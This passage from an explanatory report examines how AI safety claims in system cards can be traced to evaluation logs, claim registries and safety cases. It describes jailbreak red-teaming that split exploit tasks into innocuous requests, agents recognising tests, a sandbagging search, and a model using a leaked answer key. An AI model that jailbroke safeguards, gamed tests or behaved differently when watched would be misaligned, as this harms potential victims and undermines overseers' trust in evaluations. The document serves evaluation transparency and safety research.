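The missing counts matter more than they might seem to. The passage doesn't define the margin of ± 0.73 points. If it is a 95% confidence interval and the answers are independent, the standard formula gives the approximate number of answers:

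```
n = 0.9467 × 0.0533 / (0.0073 / 1.96)² ≈ 3,600
```

If the margin is a standard error, which is about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval, the number of answers is about 950. The same table gives Opus 5 a rate of 96.34% (± 0.16%), which by the same formula implies about 53,000 answers, or 14,000 if the margin is a standard error. On either reading, the new model's score seems to rest on about one-fifteenth as many answers as Opus 5's. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as fewer attempts per prompt or a different way of calculating the margin. Anthropic did not print the two totals, so readers can only estimate them.

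Without the run record, it is hard to judge what the failures mean. Anthropic says that most of the gap between the two models came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many failing answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic failed them for their procedural detail. Some public-health workers might call such an answer good advice, in which case 94.67% understates the model's safety. A reader with the answers could judge how many failures were of this kind. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts from each area of testing, so the records exist.

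Developers have good reasons to keep some test prompts private. Harmful prompts can help attackers, and a test becomes useless if a developer trains on its published prompts. Anthropic is more open where these risks are lower, and the card's appendix lists the questions Anthropic asked the model about its welfare in interviews. Neither reason applies to the number of prompts, the name of the judge or the temperature, which would give an attacker little help.

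OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card lets readers check at least one link in the chain, the step from a raw benchmark score to an adjusted one. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, long answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It publishes both the raw score and the average length. GPT-6 Astra's raw score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty is about 3.5 points and the adjusted score should be 64.7, which matches the card. Readers can't confirm the raw score the same way, because there is no published record behind it.

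Even a setting that a card states may be wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 said the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, at "max" effort. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected this to "high". Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but an outsider without the run record would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

### Tracing a claim about jailbreaks

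In the same September card, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. Readers have no score to recompute, because the evidence is how hard people searched, what they found and how Anthropic judged those findings.

| Link | Status | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "critical severity" | Partly stated | Four factors and an example, with a link to a separate framework |
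| Model and safeguards tested | Partly stated | Fable 5.1 by name, but no version of its safety filters |
| Internal attack test | Partly stated | The method, types of task and number of runs, but no logs |
| Outside tests | Partly stated | Testers' names, scale and outcomes, but no list of tasks |
| Outside testers' reports | Absent | Links to the companies' home pages |
| Transcripts of possible jailbreaks | Absent | A summary of 11 cases |
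| Judgement that none was critical | Partly stated | Reasons, but no ratings on the four factors |

The card has no claim inventory (a list that pairs each claim with its evidence). A reader who sees this claim in the executive summary has to search for the supporting tests, which appear about fifty pages later.

Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. A critical jailbreak would rate as severe on all four. In Anthropic's internal test, another AI model without safeguards plays the attacker. It can send Fable 5.1 up to 400 requests, is shown which ones the safeguards block and can retry from an earlier point. An automatic check determines whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Anthropic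 ran the test eight times per model and judged Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, but it also retested the older models, so the comparison within the card is fair.

Three outside companies also attacked the safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions and no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 24 scenarios. Trajectory Labs used about 74 hours and 6,500 requests to try to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws, and reported 11 possible jailbreaks.

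The claim depends mainly on how Anthropic classified those 11 cases. It classified one as permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of the ten led to no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one with the help of a weaker AI model. In three of those, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 produced. The fourth attack used Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

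On this account, Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable. Each method worked only on its own task and took a lot of manual effort, so none comes close to the definition of a critical jailbreak. Anthropic also expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided, but this is less well supported because the passage cites no test of it. If they couldn't, Fable 5.1 gave the testers real help in four cases, and the safeguards are weaker than the summary suggests, even if no single jailbreak was critical. Someone with the transcripts could test this by giving a less capable model the same tasks.

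Outside testers can fill some of these gaps by publishing their own reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, states in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) when it had access to OpenAI's model and which safeguards were active in each version it tested. All the versions used the same checkpoint. An early one, with the external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio also links to a technical report with its full results, methods and limitations, so readers can trace its claims further than those of the three companies in Anthropic's card.

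## Which tools record an evaluation run well enough to follow it back?

A harness can automatically save many of the details that system cards leave out. Inspect is a widely used open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its logs record most of the links between a score and the test that produced it, but they can't identify the weights of a model that the tester accesses over the internet.

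### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect writes a log for each test of a model. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the format, lists its fields, of which these matter most for tracing a claim:

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Status | Whether the run succeeded, failed, stopped early or never finished |
| Task | Name, version, source file and options |
| Dataset | Name, location, number of items and their IDs |
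| Model | Name, options, and any other models with a role in the test |
| Settings | Sampling settings, repeats, and limits on time, messages and tokens |
| Code | The code's saved version and the versions of installed packages |
| Samples | For each item, the input, the full conversation and the output |
| Scores | Each verdict, with any explanation, and the totals |
| Errors | Errors that stopped an item or the whole run, and errors followed by a retry |
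| Later changes | Edits to scores and labels, and settings changed during the run |

If a developer had used Inspect for the invented test in which a model refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts, the log would include the 120 answers that weren't refusals. It would also list separately the number of prompts planned, the number completed, and the number each scorer graded. If errors had stopped 50 prompts, the log would show 1,950 completed out of 2,000.

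The code entry contains the ID of a commit, a saved version of the code in the version-control system Git. It also has a flag for uncommitted changes at the start of the run. If the flag is on, the commit doesn't fully identify the code, and this entry has no copy of the changes. Another field lists fallbacks, in which a different model answered in place of the one under test. This would help with a model like Claude Fable 5, which redirects some requests to a weaker model.

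A tester can switch off the detailed sample entries, which makes the log much less useful. Even with them on, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors.

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to change a log after the run, such as when a judge model has misread an answer. Inspect's editing tools keep a history of each score and can store who invalidated an item, when and why. UK AISI's *inspect log* also lists a command that excludes items from a finished log's totals. A careful reader would therefore recalculate the headline score from the individual items.

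### HELM and lm-evaluation-harness

Two other common harnesses, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, save similar information in different places. The comparison below draws on *Every Eval Ever* by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), who wrote software to read the output of all three.

| | Inspect | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One log file | A folder with several files | A results file and optional sample files |
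| Prompts and answers | In the log, unless switched off | In a file of requests | Only in the sample files |
| Score for each item | In the log, unless switched off | In a file of statistics | Only in the sample files |
| Settings | In the log | In the run description and the file of requests | In the results file |

The optional sample files are the most important difference. Without them, lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the totals, and this mistake prevented an item-by-item comparison in *AuditKIT*. With them, the harness also saves hashes of each question, prompt and correct answer. Two teams can then compare hashes to check whether they used the same prompts, without exchanging the text.

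### Converting logs to a common format

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for evaluation results, and it supplied the results that Reuel and colleagues audited. Batzner's team built converters for the three harnesses, and volunteers added others for public leaderboards. A converter reads the original files, finds the model, settings and scores, and writes them under standard names. It can sometimes identify the model more precisely than the tester did. For example, if an Inspect log names the model as "gpt-4o-mini" but the provider's response gives the dated version "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", the converter uses the dated version.

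In simplified form, the record for the invented refusal test might look like this:

```
source:    evaluation run, by the model's developer
model:     examplelab/model-1
platform:  unknown
settings:  temperature 0, at most 1,000 tokens
metric:    refusal rate, higher is better
score:     0.94
samples:   2,000 rows in a companion file, checksum 7b1e...
```

The companion file has a row for each prompt, with the answer and verdict. The checksum is that file's hash. Each row can also include the ID of the score it contributed to, which helps when one run produces several scores. If the original log lacks a setting, the converter leaves it out instead of filling in a default that the tester may not have used.

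The record needs to define its metric because the same name can refer to different calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Programs calculate it as e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues report that, with the same L, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 when N was counted in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 when N was counted in words. Someone who compared the two numbers without the definitions might think the model had changed.

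Conversion can also introduce errors. If an item in an lm-evaluation-harness log has no numeric score, the converter scores it zero and marks it incorrect. In a refusal test, an ungraded answer could look like a failure to refuse. A developer who publishes a converted record should therefore publish the original log too.

The database checks that a new record has the required fields and data types, but this can't establish that the contents are true. Nobody overwrites an accepted record. A correction is a new record that links to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a label, so readers can still find the version that an earlier claim relied on.

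Batzner and colleagues used the format to find out why repeated tests disagree. They reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each item's score with HELM's published one. They couldn't compare any items on one benchmark because the order of the data had changed, so the same HELM instructions selected different examples. On another, the published answers from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. Neither problem would have been visible from the total scores alone. Some smaller disagreements remained, and researchers can't always use the format to explain them if the original log lacks details of how the model ran.

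Most results in the database lack this detail. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, but about 71% of the results came from one website for research papers. The platform that ran the model was unknown or unreported for 98% of results. A common format makes such gaps easy to count, but only the people who ran the tests can supply the missing information.

### From a benchmark's name to a particular score

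Even a complete record is hard to find if the published claim names the test too vaguely. "MATH" can mean a whole group of related maths tests, one of them, or one topic within that test. The Evaluation Cards website therefore files every score under a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
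|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH family |
| Composite | A named collection that reports several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can now see that the claim is based on accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and can check whether another model's score refers to the same questions. Paths are shorter for benchmarks that don't belong to a composite.

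The path identifies the test but not the run. Elsewhere, Reuel and colleagues give Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%, slightly below the 99.4% in the example. The difference might come from the split or from GPT-5's settings, but a reader can't tell which from the path alone and would need the record it points to.

How much that record contains depends on where it came from. One of the paper's sample records comes from the company Writer, which tested Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It lists the harness and its version and gives the score as 0.8434343434343434, which matches 167 correct answers out of the test's 198. A record of GPT-4o's results on a HELM leaderboard lists both the harness version and the platform as "unknown". HELM's own files may contain more, but this record came from the leaderboard.

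The website also has to match different names for the same thing. On samples of 200 names of each type, its matching software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors are independent, all three names would be matched correctly for about 66% of random combinations of model, metric and benchmark. Accuracy may be higher for common names, and the site keeps the original names so that readers can check the matches.

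Readers can learn little about how a test works from a benchmark's name. A proposed format called Croissant Tasks is meant to fill this gap by describing the benchmark's inputs, outputs, metrics and scoring procedure in a form that software can read. Another team could then write its own version of the test and check whether the result holds, even if the original code no longer runs. The description covers only the plan for the test, so a log of the actual run is still necessary.

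People are more likely to read results that appear where they choose a model. In February 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face started hosting contributed scores as Community Evals. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a tester can send a score there from the shared database. The score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record, where readers can find the settings behind the score and, if the tester supplied them, the individual answers.

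### What the logs miss

The biggest remaining gap is identifying a model that runs on a company's server. The provider's reply may include a dated name, which narrows the version but doesn't identify the weights as a hash would. A developer testing its own model could easily add the checkpoint's hash to the log, since Inspect has a field for extra information.

A provider can also add its own hidden system prompt or filters after the tester's request reaches its server. Even a log with every raw request and response would then omit part of what the model received.

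For tests with a judge model, the Every Eval Ever converter copies the judge's name and instructions from the Inspect log if the scoring software makes them available. But a judge that runs on another company's server is as hard to identify as the model under test.

A complete log of one run doesn't show how many other runs there were. Inspect can log failed and cancelled runs, but the developer decides which logs to publish. Every Eval Ever gives each run a random ID, which stops people from confusing two runs of the same test. But the IDs have no order, so readers can't tell from them whether a run is missing.

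Harness logs are also a poor fit for human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Batzner and colleagues say their format works best for text-based tests of a single model. A log can include a red-teamer's conversations, but it won't include her abandoned ideas, the hours she spent or her reasons for stopping unless she writes them down. These details matter for claims such as Anthropic's that it has found no critical jailbreak.

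For agents, the log has to cover the environment as well as the conversation. Inspect stores the type of sandbox (the isolated computer system where the agent works), a list of the files copied into it and its setup script. The list doesn't include the files' contents, and an agent may also use websites or other services that change later.

Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can break into a simulated company network, but a setup mistake leaves an administrator's password where the agent can read it. A score of 100% would overstate the agent's hacking ability. A reader with the setup script might spot the mistake, unless it was in the machine image that the script started from. The agent's commands could also reveal the mistake. In October 2026, UK AISI added a tab to Inspect's log viewer for recorded terminal sessions, which should make the commands easier to follow.

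Settings can also change during a run. An evaluator might raise the time limit halfway through because the agent is slow, and a system card that reported only the original limit would then be wrong for the later tasks. Inspect records such changes separately from the original settings, along with when each was made and who made it.

### Measuring whether a record is sufficient

Since every log leaves something out, it would help to measure whether a particular log contains enough to support a particular claim. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to do this for AI agents, based on whether someone could reconstruct the decision that the claim is about. It covers eight properties:

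| Property | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Action | The tool the agent used, its inputs, the result and what changed |
| Permission | The request, the decision to allow or block it, the rule and whose authority applied |
| Monitor's view | What the safety monitor could see, and its verdict |
| Policy state | The version of the rules in force at the time |
| Responsibility | Which agent, step or human approval led to the action |
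| Replay | The inputs, random seed and run ID needed to repeat the decision |
| Sufficiency for the claim | The exact claim, the properties it depends on and the evidence for each |
| Awareness of testing | Any signs that the agent recognised the test, and its reasoning |

Each property's score is the share of its required items that the log contains and links to the decision. Permission has four required items, so a log with only the request and the decision to allow it would score 0.5. The claim gets the lowest score among the properties it depends on, because an average would hide a weak one. With this log, a claim that an agent never made a payment without permission could score no more than 0.5, even if the record of payments was perfect. The results go into an Evidence Sufficiency Card, which also lists what is missing.

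So far, this is mostly a design. The software that Solozobov released in July 2026 scores a whole log instead of a single decision. It uses twelve simpler checks, such as whether the log identifies the model, the scorer and the tools. It scores each item 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, then averages the scores. The paper reports scores for four logs.

| Log | Score |
|---|---:|
| A coding agent's session, donated to a public dataset | 0.458 |
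| A web-research agent's session, with a graded answer | 0.458 |
| An Inspect log from a test of a stand-in model | 0.667 |
| An Inspect-style example written by hand | 0.833 |

The two public sessions got the same score but had different gaps. The coding session had nothing to identify a scorer, while the web-research session identified one but had an incomplete record of messages and events. The list of gaps is therefore more useful to a reader than the average. The scores are also slightly too high, because two of the twelve checks cover information supplied by the person or program doing the scoring. Without those two checks, the coding session would score 0.35.

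None of the three real logs recorded the exact model version or enough information to repeat a decision under different conditions. This supports the concern about model names, but three logs are far too few to compare harnesses. The donors of the public sessions did not intend them as safety evidence, so a low score is not a criticism of their work.

A better comparison uses two invented logs of the same customer-billing conversation, with the same successful outcome. The basic log scored 0.542. Adding a hash for the model, a description of the scorer, a named monitor and the monitor's scores raised this to 0.667. Developers can set the software to block a release when a log lacks a required item. When a scorer or monitor was required, the software blocked the basic log and passed the fuller one.

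A separate check tests whether the monitor scored every risky action. In one invented log, a payments agent took three such actions and the monitor scored all of them. In another, the monitor scored only one, so the check failed. Claiming that a monitor oversaw the agent would be misleading for the second log, but a simple check for the monitor's name would miss this because the log does name it.

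A high score does not show that the agent behaved safely, that the monitor's verdicts were right, that the test was a good one or that the record is authentic. The highest score in the study, 0.833, went to the log that was written by hand and described no real test. The score also depends on Solozobov's own choice of required items, which nobody has yet validated.

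## How can a sentence in a system card be tied to those records?

A log records what happened in one test, but a conclusion in a system card may depend on dozens of tests and on someone's judgement about them. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, it reported that an internal advisory group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the company's "High" danger threshold in any of three areas. No log contains that conclusion, so to trace it a reader would need to know which runs the group considered and why it thought they were enough.

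In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it ran its danger tests with the model at its most verbose, whereas the 74.9% coding score in the launch announcement came from the default setting. Both figures may be correct and fully logged, but each sentence has to point to the run that produced its figure.

Researchers have proposed linking claims to records by setting rules for what a report must contain, giving each claim its own record, or explaining the reasoning behind it.

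### The STREAM reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, most with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For example, a report must give a margin of uncertainty for each score, and earns full credit if it also gives the number of runs. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer should show it to an independent party and print that party's statement in the report.

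The criteria that matter most for tracing a conclusion are about its reasoning. A report must state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, and say what would prove that conclusion wrong and whether the developer decided this in advance. In the invented example of a model that refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts, the developer might have decided beforehand not to release a model that scored below 90%. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell whether the model passed comfortably or the developer chose the pass mark after seeing the score.

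Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included stating what would prove a conclusion wrong. The reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time, so the result describes good practice in early 2025.

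One of their cases shows that a traceable claim can still mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Anyone who traced the original figures to their logs would have found two genuine scores of 59% and might have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

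STREAM grades how tests are reported, not the tests themselves. Its first version leaves out red-teaming. Its checklist has no item for a link to the run record, so a report could meet every criterion with prose alone.

### Claim inventories and limits on secret evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a claim inventory with any paper that makes safety claims about frontier models. Authors would list each claim with its scope, the artefacts needed to evaluate it, its uncertainty and how much access outsiders have to the evidence.

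One of their examples, a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in the public test HarmBench, is almost identical to the invented claim. They say a reader would need the prompt set, the judge's instructions, a version identifier and the scoring rules. They also distinguish describing a test result from judging that a model is safe enough. A refusal rate alone is a description, but it becomes part of a safety claim when the author uses it to argue that the safeguards are adequate or that the company should release the model.

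Each inventory needs a scope statement that specifies the exact system tested, whether the test ran offline or in live use, the components involved, such as scoring and monitoring, and the remaining uncertainty. A claim without a proper scope statement counts as limited in scope, no matter how open the evidence is.

The proposal's most distinctive rule links the strength of a claim to the access that outsiders have:

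| Disclosure tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only |

Under this rule, a developer that let nobody see the 2,000 prompts and answers could still report the 94% as background, but could not use it to argue that its safeguards were adequate. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also uses three tiers, sorting information about biological safety tests into what developers can publish, share within trusted networks or disclose only privately. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further by penalizing secrecy, which gives developers a reason to let an auditor in.

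An invented paper illustrates the controlled tier. It claims that a model called Frontier-7B stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 weapons-related prompts. The reviewing panel accepts the claim within its stated scope but adds three caveats. The judge model disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the threshold calculation did not account for this error. The evaluation also did not test the model as an agent or check whether it recognised the test. In another claim from the same inventory, training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The mistake is harmless in an invented example, but it shows why someone should check a claim's exact wording against its numbers.

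These rules would apply to conference papers, so they would not cover system cards, which developers publish themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the prestige of peer review. This may be true of companies' papers, but it gives them little reason to change a system card. Capacity is also a problem, because the confidential panel would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle, at 40 to 60 hours each, and a long system card may contain dozens of claims.

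### A registry that can change after publication

An inventory describes the evidence at publication, but later findings can weaken that evidence. In a companion proposal, *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) suggests a claim registry. Each claim in a system card would have a unique identifier, linked to the property the claim is about, the scoring method, the test conditions, the kinds of evidence available and any current restriction on the claim. An auditor could then change a claim's entry without anyone having to rewrite the card.

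The registry extends TRACE, an audit for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The auditor copies the claim word for word and classifies its logical form. A claim might say that a model can do something, estimate how often it does it, or place the rate above or below a limit. The auditor then estimates a difference:

```
difference = rate in the test − rate in conditions like ordinary use
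```

Suppose the invented model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in the test but 88% when the same requests look like ordinary use. The results still support the statement that it refused 94% of the test prompts, but not a claim that it refuses at least 90% of harmful requests in ordinary use. The auditor would publish the original claim and the narrower one side by side, with the reason for the change.

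A single average can't reveal this problem. A model that always refuses in tests and never in ordinary use would average 50% across an equal mix of the two, and so would a model that refuses half the time in both. The registry therefore has to record the conditions behind each score. A developer that decides alone what counts as ordinary use could also choose a convenient definition. Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest that definition. They have applied TRACE only to published reports of three past incidents, and the registry is still only a proposal.

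Outsiders would also need a way to get an entry changed. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) recommends a form for challenging a claim, a named team that must respond, and published deadlines. If the challenge is right, the developer should correct the claim or run further tests.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, adapt them to AI. They divide a case into claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A fragment for the invented model might look like this:

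```
Claim:       The safeguards are adequate for general release.
Argument:    The model refuses most harmful requests and the filters
             catch most of the rest, so attackers gain little.
Evidence:    Refusal test (94% of 2,000 prompts); filter test.
Assumptions: The prompts resemble real attacks.
             The judge model recognises harmful answers.
             Attackers gain little by trying again.
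```

Once someone has written the assumptions down, a critic can challenge them one at a time. The last assumption looks weak. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who rephrased a request ten times would get past the model's refusals about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but the test behind the 94% figure can't measure it because it sent each prompt only once. To support the assumption, the developer would need a test with repeated attempts or strong evidence that the filters stop them.

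Parts of this structure already appear in system cards. OpenAI organised GPT-5's biological safeguards around three claims about robustness, enforcement and access control, and described the defences. The first claim is that "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Testing can't establish a claim this absolute, but it could support a weaker one, such as that skilled testers failed to cause such harm in a stated number of hours.

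The traditional method is harder to apply to AI because people discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not control its updates. Lee and colleagues therefore want software that updates the case after every test, a validator for regulators or accredited reviewers, and a registry of approved versions. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is much simpler to make a case for than a frontier model. A validator can check that a case is complete and consistent, but an expert still has to judge whether attackers would gain by trying again.

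### A record for the 94% claim

These proposals fit together well enough to combine in one record. All the details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim identifier | M1-017, version 1 |
| Exact wording | "The released model refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts" |
| Property | Refusal of single harmful requests in English; higher is safer |
| Form of claim | A rate measured in one test, with no estimate for ordinary use |
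| System tested | Model-1, checkpoint-7 (hash c04d...), standard system prompt, external filters off |
| Run hashes | Run record 7b1e..., prompts-v3 91af..., harness-v2 e620... |
| Scoring rule | Refusal-rule-2, which counts partial answers as failures; judge model and version named |
| Result | 1,880 refusals, 74 partial answers, 46 full answers |
| Uncertainty | 93.0% to 95.0% from sampling; human graders disagreed with the judge on 6 of 200 answers |
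| Exclusions | No prompts. Run 9 gave 91% with an older system prompt; run 11 crashed after 310 prompts |
| Access | Settings and scores public; prompts and answers open to approved auditors |
| Used to support | Claim M1-020, "the safeguards are adequate for general release" |
| Reviewer | A named engineer from outside the test team, who recounted the verdicts and read 100 answers |
| Status | Supported if the wording adds "in English, with external filters off" |

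The reviewer arrives at the correction by comparing two fields. A customer would probably take "the released model" to mean the product, including its filters, but the test covered only the model. Adding a few words to the card would fix this.

The uncertainty field needs two entries because they measure different things. The range from 93.0% to 95.0% allows for the luck of which prompts were in the test:

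```
0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000) ≈ 0.94 ± 0.010
```

The ± 1 point margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The judge and the human graders disagreed on six of 200 verdicts, or 3%, which would be about 60 verdicts in the full test. If the graders were right and the judge had mistaken a harmful answer for a refusal every time, the true refusal rate would be about 91%. If the judge had always mistaken a refusal for a harmful answer, it would be about 97%. The judge's errors could therefore add more uncertainty than the limited size of the test, and a card that gave only ± 1 point would suggest too much precision.

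The "used to support" field connects a measured rate to the decision that depends on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly recommends that evaluators state what a test is for and which uses it should inform. The exclusions field still depends on the developer to list every run.

### Claims that rest on judgement

Red-teaming and expert opinion seldom produce a number that can be recomputed, so an argument links the claim to the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, provides a good published example. It spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning model, and one of its conclusions in OpenAI's system card is that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster.

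METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a range from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. It also used another AI model to search 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, and found no clear evidence. However, people who read some of the runs noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach. A record of METR's conclusion should include both findings, because the automatic search alone looks more reassuring than the two together.

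The rest of the argument depends on what OpenAI told METR. A table in the card pairs each of METR's main assumptions with examples of assertions from OpenAI. For instance, METR assumed that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information, and OpenAI stated that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning. Readers can trace the assumption to OpenAI's statement, but no further. METR says such background information made it much more confident than in its earlier evaluations, so it relied heavily on evidence that readers can't inspect. The table is still useful because, if someone later discovered that training had put pressure on the model's reasoning, readers would know which of METR's conclusions to reconsider.

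A record of an expert's verdict should include her reasons and any dissent. STREAM has a criterion for notable disagreements about results. For Anthropic's claim about critical jailbreaks in Fable 5.1, the record could list each of the 11 possible jailbreaks with a transcript hash and severity ratings. A critic could then dispute a single rating instead of having to accept or reject the whole judgement.

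### When part of the evidence turns out to be wrong

Links from claims to runs can also be followed in reverse, so someone who finds a fault in a prompt set or a judge can find every claim that depends on it. A small example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can research difficult questions on the web, the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount one incident in which it recognised the test, found the answer key and used it.

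After publishing the card, Anthropic improved its method for detecting such answers and found three more in the best single-agent result. It marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a test with several agents working together, it found 11 suspect answers and reran those questions with the leaks blocked. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make these precise corrections because it had results for each question. However, it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so claims based on other single-agent set-ups should stay under review.

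A much larger fault affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used the benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk from autonomous action, so a fault in the tests could affect safety claims. OpenAI created this version because the original benchmark underestimated models' abilities. Its reviewers discarded 68.3% of the problems they screened, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new version.

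Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix could still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

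OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems might therefore have caused most of the best model's remaining failures.

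Scores could be too low because the tests rejected correct work, but they could also be too high because models remembered the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of some problems or their solutions, which must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The safety claims most in need of review are those that a model falls below a danger threshold, since a test that underestimates ability could make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI included 477 of the problems among GPT-5's tests for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists a "hard subset" of the benchmark among its tests for automated AI research. The faulty problems may be more common in a hard subset, since the audit found them among problems that o3 struggled with. A registry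 could apply the following rules:

| Type of claim | Action |
|---|---|
| A model's score on SWE-bench Verified | Mark for review and rescore without the faulty problems |
| One model codes better than another, based on these scores | Mark for review, since they may remember different problems |
| A model is below a threshold, with the benchmark among the evidence | Mark for review first, and test the conclusion without the benchmark |
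| A model refuses harmful requests | Leave unchanged |

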